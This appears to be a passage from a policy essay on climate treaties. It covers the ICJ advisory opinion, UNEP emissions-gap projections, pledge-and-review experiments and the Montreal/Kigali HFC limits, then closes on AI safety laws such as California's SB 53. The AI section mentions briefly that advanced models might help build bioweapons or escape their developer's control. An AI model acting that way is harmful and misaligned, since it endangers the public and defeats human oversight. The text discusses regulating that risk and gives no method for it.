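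But a state has to bring a case first, and the opinion doesn't change the rule that both states must have accepted the court's authority. A large emitter that hasn't accepted it can ignore a small island state's complaint.

The opinion also applies to countries outside the treaties. Under customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, every state must take care to prevent serious harm to the climate. A country that stays outside the treaties and doesn't cooperate in some equivalent way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies are good enough. The US therefore still has legal duties on climate change after leaving the Paris Agreement, though they are hard to enforce.

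The opinion creates a problem for American supporters of the agreement. Obama's lawyers argued that he could join without the Senate because the content of the pledges was not binding, but the court has now found that international law limits that content. A president who wants to rejoin by executive act will have to argue that the opinion is wrong or that these limits are too loose to require the Senate's consent, and opponents will quote the judges in reply.

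### What states and courts have done with the opinion

Two other international courts had reached similar conclusions. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an opinion in May 2024 on greenhouse gases as a form of marine pollution, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published one on climate change and human rights in July 2025. Le Moli finds that all three courts recognise binding duties that go beyond the Paris Agreement.

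On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly backed the International Court of Justice's opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The resolution describes the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and calls on all states to comply with it. allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026) lists the eight opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the US and Yemen. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that the US had pressured Vanuatu to withdraw the text.

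The vote is a sign of wide support, but it required very little of the governments that voted yes. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and this one gave no country a new target. Many of the 141 governments would object if told that their own pledge was too weak.

The opinion is likely to have more effect in national courts, which can rule against their own governments without their consent. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright expects the non-binding opinion to carry substantial legal weight, and the International Bar Association's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action* describes the resolution as a touchstone for future climate cases. Some judges have already cited the opinion. Internazionale gives the example of a ruling that the Dutch government had not done enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that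 belongs to the Netherlands.

In 2019, before the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on climate change, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the government cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The case rested on human rights law, and the figure came from a range that climate scientists had given for developed countries as a group. The International Court of Justice did not set a figure for any country, so a judge who wants to order a specific cut will still have to find the number elsewhere.

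## What national pledges have achieved since 2015

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that the world would warm by about 2.6°C by 2100 if governments kept their climate pledges, and by 2.8°C if they only continued their current policies. Both figures are far above the Paris Agreement's goal but well below the forecasts from 2015. It is much harder to work out how much of the fall in forecast warming the pledges caused.

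### The emissions gap

Each year UNEP calculates the emissions gap, which is the difference between the cuts governments have promised and the cuts the temperature goals require. World greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The percentages below are cuts from that level, and come from the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

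| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries keep their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Some poorer countries promise deeper cuts if they get outside help. Even if that help comes and every country keeps its pledge, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes too high for the 2°C path and 16 billion too high for the 1.5°C path.

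UNEP now uses a less demanding path to 1.5°C. The old path assumed that deep cuts would start in 2020 and that warming would exceed 1.5°C by less than a tenth of a degree. Those cuts did not happen, so the new path starts in 2025 and allows warming to peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before it falls. Against the old path, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, warns that the gap shrank only because the benchmark was weakened, and that this is not a sign of progress.

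The new path also depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, or about eight years of current emissions, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

### How the warming projections work

*UNEP* (Tandon and Keating, 2025), a Carbon Brief article about the previous year's report, explains how researchers project warming. They first estimate emissions up to 2035 in several scenarios. One assumes that governments carry out the policies they have already adopted, and others assume that they also meet their pledges. They then extend each scenario to 2100 and put the emissions into FaIR, a simple climate model that can stand in for much larger ones. The headline figure is the level that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below, so a projection of 2.8°C leaves a one in three chance of greater warming.

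The estimate of warming by 2100 depends heavily on what happens after 2035, when the pledges end. The researchers have to assume that governments keep making a similar effort for the remaining 65 years, which gives 2.6°C. Countries' targets for net-zero emissions are usually set for the middle of the century, when today's ministers will no longer be in office. If the researchers assume that every country also reaches its target, the estimate falls to 2.1°C.

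The table compares UNEP's projections with those in *Warming Projections Global Update* (November 2026) by Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies.

| Scenario | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Those pledges plus binding long-term targets | – | 2.1°C |
| All pledges and net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

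The two figures measure slightly different things. Climate Action Tracker has traditionally reported the median, the level that warming is as likely to exceed as not. A median of 2.7°C implies more warming than a two-thirds chance of staying below 2.8°C. The two groups also treat pledges differently. If a country's target is weaker than what its policies will achieve, Climate Action Tracker bases its estimate on the policies instead.

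Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies has a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. A change of 0.1°C from one year to the next can still be informative if it comes from new policies, because much of that range reflects uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions, which affects both years' estimates alike. In 2026, Climate Action Tracker raised its estimate from 2.6 to 2.7°C, but mainly because it had updated its historical data and refined its projections.

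### What the American exit added

UNEP's projected warming under the pledges was 0.1°C higher in 2026 than in 2025, which UNEP attributed to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions. Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, said the change in American policy would probably add a tenth of a degree by 2100, according to an Associated Press story published by Naharnet, *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026). Climate Action Tracker estimates that dropping the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C, but this isn't independent confirmation because UNEP used Climate Action Tracker's data.

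These estimates show how removing an American pledge changes the forecast, which is different from the effect on the atmosphere because the US might have missed its target anyway. In 2025 UNEP expected the world's emissions in 2030 to exceed the pledged level by 5 to 7 billion tonnes. Tandon and Keating report that the American exit would reduce this shortfall by about 2 billion tonnes, only because a target that the US was going to miss would no longer count. The exit would also widen the emissions gap by 2 billion tonnes.

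American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered. UNEP calculated that this was by far the largest increase of any country.

Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, told the Associated Press that the true American effect is probably larger, because other countries ease off when the US does little. One would expect this if governments cut emissions partly in return for each other's cuts, but the evidence for it so far is weak. Climate Action Tracker lists Canada and New Zealand alongside the US as rolling back their climate policies, but both have had domestic reasons to do so.

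### Why the forecasts have improved since 2015

UNEP estimates that the policies governments had when they adopted the Paris Agreement would have led to warming of just below 4°C, and that current policies would lead to 2.8°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives a lower starting point of 3 to 3.5°C, which probably refers to the warming expected if countries had kept their first pledges. The outlook has improved by more than a degree on the first measure and by at least 0.4°C on the second.

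Some of the fall in projected warming comes from revised methods. In 2025 UNEP's projections for the pledges were 0.3°C lower than a year earlier, but 0.1°C of that came from changes in method, and UNEP expected the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. The remaining 0.1°C was the combined effect of what all the other governments had done.

Recorded emissions are better evidence because they don't depend on assumptions about the distant future. They grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher. The pandemic and slower economic growth in China account for part of the difference. Emissions were roughly flat in 2025, but only because those from land use fell by about half a billion tonnes, partly thanks to fewer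 wildfires. Emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.4 to 1.1 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

Over the same decade, solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and the use of coal and oil grew more slowly than expected. In 2025 clean sources met all of the growth in the world's electricity demand. UNEP's 2025 report projected for the first time that China's emissions would peak that year, because renewable generation was growing faster than demand for power. The report still slightly raised its projection of world emissions in 2030 under current policies, mainly because policy reversals had added about a billion tonnes to the American figure. It slightly lowered its projection for 2035, because lower estimates for other countries outweighed the American increase.

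A company that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest way to generate electricity isn't carrying out a climate pledge. But government policy helped make solar panels cheap. German subsidies created much of the early demand, and Chinese factories, with government support, brought down the cost of production. Those policies began years before 2015, so they count in favour of climate policy generally, but not the Paris Agreement in particular. UNEP and the studies of carbon pricing also find evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions directly.

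The timing makes it hard to credit the improvement to the agreement's five-yearly cycle of stronger pledges. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies stayed at 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024, and it judges that climate action has stalled for five years in a row, with good and bad decisions cancelling each other out. Most of the improvement had therefore happened by 2021, before the first global stocktake and the pledges meant to respond to it.

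### The pledges for 2035

New pledges were due in February 2025, and 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline. By September, 64 parties had submitted or announced one. *The new NDCs for 2035*, a study by PBL, the Dutch government's environmental research agency, counts 104 by the end of March 2026, out of 180 parties with an active pledge. By October, about two-thirds of all countries had submitted one.

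The agreement's compliance committee can do no more about a missing pledge than issue a public statement. This may embarrass a government that is the only one late, but it is unlikely to trouble one when nearly all the others are late too.

The pledges themselves were a bigger disappointment than the delay. PBL expects them to cut world emissions by 8 to 9 per cent between 2019 and 2035, or by 11 to 12 per cent if poorer countries receive outside help. Both figures are far short of the 60 per cent cut in the 2023 stocktake. The stocktake had also called for faster cuts by 2030, but by September 2025 only 13 countries, with less than 1 per cent of world emissions, had updated their targets for that year. No member of the G20, the group of the largest economies, had strengthened its 2030 target.

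PBL also compared each of 14 pledges from G20 members with the member's own net-zero target and with several ways of dividing up the emission cuts the world needs, some based on cost and others on fairness. Eight pledges were in line with the member's net-zero target. Only five matched any division consistent with 1.5°C, but almost all 14 matched at least one consistent with 2°C.

That last result helps explain how each government can defend its own pledge even though the pledges together fall short. A country with high past emissions can choose a method based on cost, while a country with low emissions per person can choose one based on fairness.

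The second stocktake was due to begin at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. UNEP wanted governments to use it to make their shared goals more specific and extend them to 2035 and 2040. According to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026), a goal in line with the new 1.5°C path would cut coal's share of the world's energy by at least 55 per cent by 2035, oil's by 15 per cent and gas's by 5 per cent. The first stocktake had called on countries to move away from fossil fuels but set no such figures. Specific goals are hard to agree on, perhaps because they would make it easier to see which governments were falling behind.

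### Pledges in the laboratory

Researchers can't observe the past decade without the Paris Agreement, but they can compare groups that play a game with pledges and review to groups that play it without. *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports an experiment of this kind. Each group chose a collective target, and each player announced a pledge. The players then decided how much to contribute to a public good that benefited the whole group, and they were free to break their pledges. Some versions of the game added a review, modelled on the one planned in Paris, in which players could show approval or disapproval of what the others were doing.

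The review was more likely to raise targets and pledges than contributions, and where it did raise average contributions, the effect was fairly small. The players seem to have cared more about looking generous than about being generous when their own money was at stake.

Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) tested an alternative to individual pledges in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*. Their players also negotiated contributions to a public good, and they differed in how much they benefited from it and what contributing cost them. In some versions, each player negotiated an individual commitment, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. In others, the group negotiated either one commitment that applied equally to everyone, comparable to a minimum carbon price, or a common agreement with different terms for each player, as in the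 Kyoto Protocol. Participation was always voluntary. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation whether or not commitments were enforceable, and enforcement increased cooperation most under this design.

The ten-country example shows why a common commitment could help. Suppose that each country can make several cuts, and that every cut still costs the country making it 5 units and gives each of the ten 1 unit. A country that adds one cut to its own pledge loses 5 units and gains 1. Now suppose that each country proposes a number of cuts, and that all ten must make the lowest number proposed. If nine countries propose three cuts and the tenth proposes two, the tenth can raise the number for everyone by changing its proposal to three. This costs it 5 units and gives it 10, because all ten countries make an extra cut. It also can't free ride by proposing less, because a lower proposal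 reduces the cuts the others must make.

This rule is weak because the least willing country sets the level for all. An oil exporter that expects to lose from any climate policy would propose zero. The others could go ahead without it, but the exporter would then be a free rider again. A uniform carbon price also requires the same of India as of Germany, which is India's objection to the EU's border charge.

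It is risky to apply either experiment to governments. The participants in such games are usually students who play for small sums and answer only to themselves, whereas a minister has to think about the next election and the coal industry. The small stakes probably make participants more generous than states, since a student who cooperates loses only a few euros, while a government may have to close a steelworks. That would make the weak effect of the review even more worrying.

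However, laboratory games also leave out most of the ways a review might change a country's behaviour. No newspaper reports that a player has broken a pledge, no campaign group sues over it, and no opposition party brings it up in parliament. Putnam's account of the 1978 Bonn summit suggests that foreign pressure works by strengthening people inside a government who already want the policy, an effect that can't occur when each player is a single student. A game also ends within hours, while the Paris reviews are supposed to work over decades.

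The experiments are therefore better for comparing sets of rules than for predicting how large an effect will be. They are good evidence that disapproval from other players does little by itself to make people keep a promise. If the Paris reviews work, it is probably because of what happens within each country afterwards.

### Did the pledges change anything?

UNEP called the Paris Agreement "pivotal" in lowering its temperature projections. *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035* (Aris, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the UN's climate office forecast world emissions about 10 per cent lower in 2035 than in 2019, the office's first forecast of an absolute fall. Its head, Simon Stiell, said humanity was "clearly bending the emissions curve downwards". On this favourable view of the agreement, countries such as China and India accepted it because they could choose their own targets.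 They then had to prepare plans, publish data and explain themselves every few years, which slowly shifted their policies. A stricter treaty would have left many of them out, as Kyoto did.

Barrett is the best-known sceptic. He had earlier argued that states mostly join treaties that commit them to what they would have done anyway. Pledges that governments write for themselves make this even easier. He and Dannenberg concluded from their experiment that negotiators should start work on other approaches as well as carrying out the Paris Agreement.

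UNEP's 2025 report projected that Turkey and Russia would exceed their promised emission cuts without any extra effort. Rogelj observes that the countries on track to meet their targets have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends. If a government promises less than it already expects to achieve, meeting the target is no evidence that the agreement works.

But some pledges go beyond existing plans. UNEP finds that current policies would fall several billion tonnes short of meeting the pledges. It expected Britain and Canada, among others, to miss their targets, which means that they promised more than their policies would deliver. Sceptics would have a stronger case if they argued that many of the easy pledges change nothing and that governments may not keep the harder ones. Even if governments kept them all, UNEP's warming projection would fall by only 0.2°C.

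Researchers could test the two views by checking whether each country's emissions fell below independent forecasts made just before it announced its pledge. The comparison would have to allow for the falling price of solar and wind power, which would have lowered emissions with or without a pledge. Researchers could also check whether governments passed new laws to meet their targets, and whether countries that reviewers had criticised did more the next time. The 2035 pledges are a poor result on that last test, because countries responded so little to the stocktake when they set them.

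Aichele and Felbermayr compared members and non-members of the Kyoto Protocol, but a similar comparison is hardly possible for the Paris Agreement because almost every country joined. The American exit offers a partial substitute. If the pledges work because countries respond to each other, other governments should weaken their targets or policies in the years after the US exit. If they don't, their pledges may only ever have reflected their own interests, or the agreement may be making them keep their pledges. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence from inside governments, such as cabinet papers showing whether ministers had wanted to do less.

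## The Kigali Amendment, a binding climate limit that the US Senate approved

On 21 September 2022 the US Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve the Kigali Amendment, which sets binding limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Refrigerators and air conditioners use HFCs, some of which warm the planet thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Algya (2022), in *The Kigali Amendment*, calls the amendment the first climate treaty the Senate had approved in decades. It adds the limits to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

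### National bans before the treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could drift up to it and destroy ozone. Nobody had yet observed any damage, but American consumers began to avoid CFC sprays, and the US banned most of them in 1978. According to Jehn (2026), Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden also regulated CFCs before there was a treaty.

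During the treaty negotiations of the 1980s, the largest producer, DuPont, and the American industry's lobby group supported international limits. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, explains that they expected stricter American rules in any case and didn't want foreign competitors to escape them. Companies that developed substitutes would also gain customers abroad.

Jehn and DeSombre disagree about whether the substitutes came before the treaty or after it. Jehn writes that the producers changed their minds only once they had found substitutes. But DuPont had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and started again in 1986, when governments were already negotiating limits. That year the lobby group reported that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available in the foreseeable future. In 1988, DuPont and others announced competitively priced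 substitutes for several uses. Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they were worth developing only if customers would have to buy them.

DeSombre's dates are good evidence that the prospect of regulation restarted the research. However, DuPont had already replaced CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, so it had some reason to expect it could replace them in other products.

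### Deadlines, a trade ban and a fund

The Montreal Protocol originally required rich countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of the 1986 level by 1999. The parties later changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. They could act quickly because a two-thirds vote, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the schedule for a gas the treaty already covers. Such a change binds every party six months after notification, even those that voted against it. In contrast, Kyoto's second set of targets took eight years to enter into force.

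Members also agreed not to trade the controlled gases with non-members. The ten-country example, in which a cut costs a country 5 units and gives every country 1, shows how the trade ban changes a country's choice. Suppose one country imports all its CFCs and would lose 8 units if it lost them overnight. Another makes its own and would lose only export sales worth 1 unit. The table leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, which each country gets either way.

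| Situation | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Any country, no trade ban | −4 | 0 |
| Importer, all its suppliers are members | −4 | −8 |
| Importer, members supply a quarter of its CFCs | −4 | −2 |
| Producer | −4 | −1 |
| Producer that gets 4 units from a fund if it joins | 0 | −1 |

The ban presses importing countries to join if most of their suppliers have joined, but it puts little pressure on a country that can supply itself. If such a country stays out, it can also supply other non-members, which weakens the ban.

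By 1989 Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among the developing countries in the treaty. China and India could make their own CFCs and stayed out, although the treaty gave developing countries with low consumption per person an extra ten years to comply. One estimate at the time was that China and India would account for a third of the world's CFC use by 2008.

In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined at once, and India and Brazil followed in 1992. By early 1999 rich countries had paid in more than $847 million.

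The trade ban was also a more credible threat than most because it partly benefited the countries imposing it, whereas Barrett usually objects that penalties hurt them. Members lost some exports to non-members, but they also kept cheap foreign CFCs from undercutting their own companies' substitutes.

The extra time and the fund gave developing countries an incentive to expand production, since they could later be eligible for money to shut it down. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, ozone-destroying gases used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee stopped this kind of payment. Smuggling of CFCs was another problem, partly because the US taxed them heavily to speed up the switch away from them. Industry estimates suggested that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market.

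In 2000 DeSombre still wasn't sure that the large developing countries would give up these gases, but they largely did. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out by 2026.

### The limits on HFCs

HFCs were among the replacements for CFCs. They do not damage the ozone layer, so the protocol did not originally cover them. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding them in 2009, and the US, Canada and Mexico soon made their own proposal. The 54 countries of the African group backed the idea in 2015, according to IGSD (2016), a research institute that supported the amendment. The protocol's 197 parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016.

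Each country must reduce its production and consumption from its own baseline.

| Group | First limit | Next step | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% cut in 2024 | 85% by 2036 |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% cut in 2025 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | Cuts from 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
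| Ten hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | Freeze in 2028 | Cuts from 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

The ten hot countries got more time because some substitutes work less well in high temperatures.

The freezes leave most developing countries room to increase their HFC use. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2018), the baseline for these countries is their average HFC use in 2020 to 2022 plus 65 per cent of their baseline for HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants. A country with an average HFC use of 100 units and an HCFC baseline of 100 units could therefore raise its HFC use to 165 units and still comply with the freeze.

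The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) extends the protocol's ban on trade with non-members to HFCs from 2033. If a member breaks the rules, the parties can also suspend its rights under the protocol, including its trading rights and its access to the fund. Canada escaped Kyoto's penalties by leaving, but a country that left the Montreal Protocol would face the trade ban. The limits are therefore more enforceable than Kyoto's targets were.

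The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) estimates that the schedule will prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. The schedule would avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. These figures are relative to a forecast in which HFC emissions almost triple between 2020 and 2050. Some governments would probably have limited HFCs anyway, so the amendment's effect is likely to be smaller.

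### How the US ratified it

President Obama's administration helped negotiate the amendment, but Obama left office three months after its adoption. President Trump never sent it to the Senate, although a group of Republicans asked him to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

Congress instead passed a domestic law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Trump signed in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill. It requires the US to cut its production and consumption of HFCs by 85 per cent, on the same timetable as the Kigali Amendment. In 2021 the EPA issued the rule that put these cuts into effect, and President Biden sent the treaty to the Senate.

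The Senate's approval changed little at home, as the National Law Review's *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022) points out. Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from Robert Byrd's state of West Virginia, described the existing domestic powers in a statement printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022). Because the federal government already had these powers, a senator who worried about new ones could not have blocked any by voting against the amendment.

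Manufacturers also wanted the treaty, which was unusual for a climate agreement. The State Department predicted that ratification would support 33,000 new manufacturing jobs and bring $12.5 billion of investment over ten years, though these numbers came from a government that was promoting the treaty. Without ratification, American companies would also have faced the trade ban from 2033.

The treaty needed 64 of the 96 votes cast and got 69. Friedman and Davenport (2022) report in *Senate Ratifies Pact to Curb Broad Category of Potent Greenhouse Gases* that 21 Republicans voted for it. One was Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who had attacked the planned Kyoto treaty in 1997 on behalf of his state's coal miners.

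Congress passed a law limiting HFCs before the US ratified the amendment, which supports the argument that the US should pass a domestic law before it ratifies a treaty. But the US had negotiated the amendment and agreed to it in 2016, before Congress set any national limit on HFCs.

### Would it have passed the test of 1997?

The Byrd-Hagel resolution concerned agreements under the UNFCCC, so it didn't formally apply to Kigali. Its two conditions were that developing countries take on scheduled commitments in the same compliance period and that the agreement not seriously harm the American economy.

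Kigali clearly gives developing countries specific, scheduled and binding commitments. Whether they fall within the same period depends on which senator's interpretation is used. China's freeze began five years after the first American cut. China's first cut comes ten years after the American one, and India's 13 years after. This timetable would not have satisfied Trent Lott, who wanted the same rules at the same time. John Kerry had mentioned gaps of up to five years, so China's freeze would just have satisfied him. Kigali is closest to Byrd's version, which let poorer countries start with small but binding commitments.

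Complaints about China had helped to unite the Senate against a treaty in 1997, and senators raised them again in 2022. The Congressional Record shows that, before the final vote, they amended the resolution of ratification to add a condition. In it they declared that China is not a developing country and directed the secretary of state to propose that the protocol stop treating it as one.

The best evidence that the Kigali Amendment met the economic condition is that the companies facing its limits supported them. Unlike with Kyoto, senators had no long list of threatened factories to read out.

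### When companies want their rules to apply abroad

DeSombre's book *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, which the political scientist Dimitris Stevis reviewed, also examined why the US tries to extend its environmental rules to other countries. Its cases cover endangered species, air pollution and ocean fishing. DeSombre found that the US pushed other countries to adopt its rules when environmentalists and the regulated companies both stood to gain, and that neither group succeeded without the other. Such an alliance is known as "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers who supported bans on alcohol and the smugglers who profited from them.

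Whether other countries then adopted the rules depended mainly on American market power and believable threats. A threat to close the American market was more believable if American companies wanted it closed. Ozone was the most successful case, but attempts to change how other countries fished for tuna in their own waters failed.

Stevis objects that the book treats the government as only responding to pressure from these groups. He also doubts that the findings apply to less powerful countries, which mostly have to adjust to rules made by others. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, partly answers the first objection by tracing the debates within the Reagan administration. Militello likewise describes the protocol as a way to impose on the world a level of protection that the US already had.

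The argument also helps explain Kyoto. No American company faced a national limit on carbon dioxide in 1997, so none had a reason to want its competitors to face one too. But a domestic limit isn't always enough to make companies want one abroad. Many European factories have had a limit since 2005, and some of their governments are now trying to weaken it. A company is likely to ask for the same rule abroad only if it thinks, as American CFC producers did in 1986, that it can't get rid of the rule at home.

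### Compliance and American policy in 2026

By 18 November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). All but one of the developed countries had met their 2019 and 2024 targets, and almost all developing countries with a 2024 freeze had complied, according to a July draft of the Ozone Secretariat's briefing, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries, both began to fall before any limit applied. The limits alone do not easily explain this, though some governments and companies may have been preparing for them.

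This record is based on what countries report. Atmospheric measurements show much more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making another refrigerant, than the reports account for. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says this raises doubts about compliance. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily.

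Countries at the same meeting agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. allAfrica reported during the talks that the treaty's expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The US had argued in 2025 that the previous budget, of almost $1 billion, was too high. The unspent money gives that argument some support, but developing countries will need more once they have to make cuts rather than just hold to a freeze.

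The US remains a party to the amendment although it has left the Paris Agreement. The Trump administration has kept the national limit on the supply of HFCs but loosened the rules on which gases new equipment may use. Under a rule that the EPA finalised on 21 May 2026, supermarkets have until 2032 to switch to gases with low warming effects in new systems. Until then, the gases may have up to 1,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, whereas the earlier rule would have set the limit at 150 or 300, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The EPA (2026) estimates savings of more than $900 million. The agency also accepts that it must carry out the AIM Act unless Congress changes the law.

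The savings may turn out smaller, because the total supply of HFCs still has to shrink. Supermarkets that install HFC systems now will later compete for scarcer and more expensive gas.

Some companies that had prepared for the earlier deadlines wanted to keep them. *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a backlash from American manufacturers. In June, trade groups for the cooling industry sued the EPA, and one called the change "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). Eighteen states, Washington DC and New York City also sued in July.

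DeSombre's argument would lead us to expect this alliance of environmentalists and companies, but industry was not united. Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that Vice President JD Vance had visited in 2025, sued because it thought the EPA had not relaxed the rules enough, according to McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*.

### Good design or an easy problem?

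A sceptic would say that Montreal and Kigali succeeded because the problem was easy. A limited number of chemicals with particular industrial uses did the damage. HFCs make up only about 2 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, while burning coal, oil and gas still supplies most of the world's energy. DeSombre, who admires the Montreal Protocol, calls it "remarkably particular" for reasons like these. The countries most worried about the ozone layer had also done most of the damage, so they were willing to regulate their own companies.

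The American spray-can ban of 1978 supports the sceptic's view. If a cut in the ten-country example costs 0.8 units instead of 5, each country gains 0.2 units by cutting alone, so there is no free riding to prevent. Some early restrictions on CFCs were probably worth adopting alone in the same way.

The treaty's defenders reply that it made the problem easier. Negotiations restarted the search for substitutes, the trade ban gave makers of substitutes a larger guaranteed market, and the fund lowered the cost for poorer countries. The best evidence is that China and India both stayed out when the treaty offered a trade ban and extra time, then joined within two years of the decision to create a fund. The chemistry of the ozone layer had not changed, but substitutes were improving in those years, so the fund may not fully explain why they joined. Still, China's immediate decision to join suggests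 that the fund mattered a great deal.

The same tools would be much harder to use on carbon dioxide. The new money for the Multilateral Fund is $120 million a year, while rich countries promised $100 billion a year for climate finance at Copenhagen, more than 800 times as much. The trade ban on CFCs affected a few chemicals, but a ban on goods made with fossil fuels would stop most trade, so few governments would expect anyone to enforce it. The EU's border charge is more credible partly because it is much milder.

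DuPont could also sell the replacement for the product it was giving up. A coal company usually can't do the same, because its mines and miners are of no use for making solar panels, and no treaty rule can easily change that.

Kigali is therefore good evidence for the approach Barrett came to prefer, with separate agreements for particular gases and industries. It is weaker evidence that a better-designed Kyoto would have worked. Governments have made clean energy cheaper without a treaty, which may eventually make carbon dioxide more like CFCs. But if clean energy becomes cheap enough, countries will switch to it for their own benefit. A binding limit will then be easier to agree on, partly because countries will need it less.

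## AI laws that let developers set their own risk thresholds

The most advanced AI models may one day help someone make a biological weapon, or escape their developer's control. As with greenhouse gases, the harm could reach other countries, and a company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to companies that don't. California, New York and the EU have adopted rules that resemble the Paris Agreement, because each developer sets its own risk limit, just as each country sets its own emissions target. But California and New York can fine a company for breaking its limit.

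A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer states which model abilities it considers dangerous, the level of ability at which it will act (the threshold), and what it will do then.

### From voluntary promises to law

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if the company couldn't keep the model's risks below them. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and nobody could penalise them for breaking the promise.

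California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 had itself lost several provisions before it passed. An earlier version, described in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety rules. The bill's authors dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

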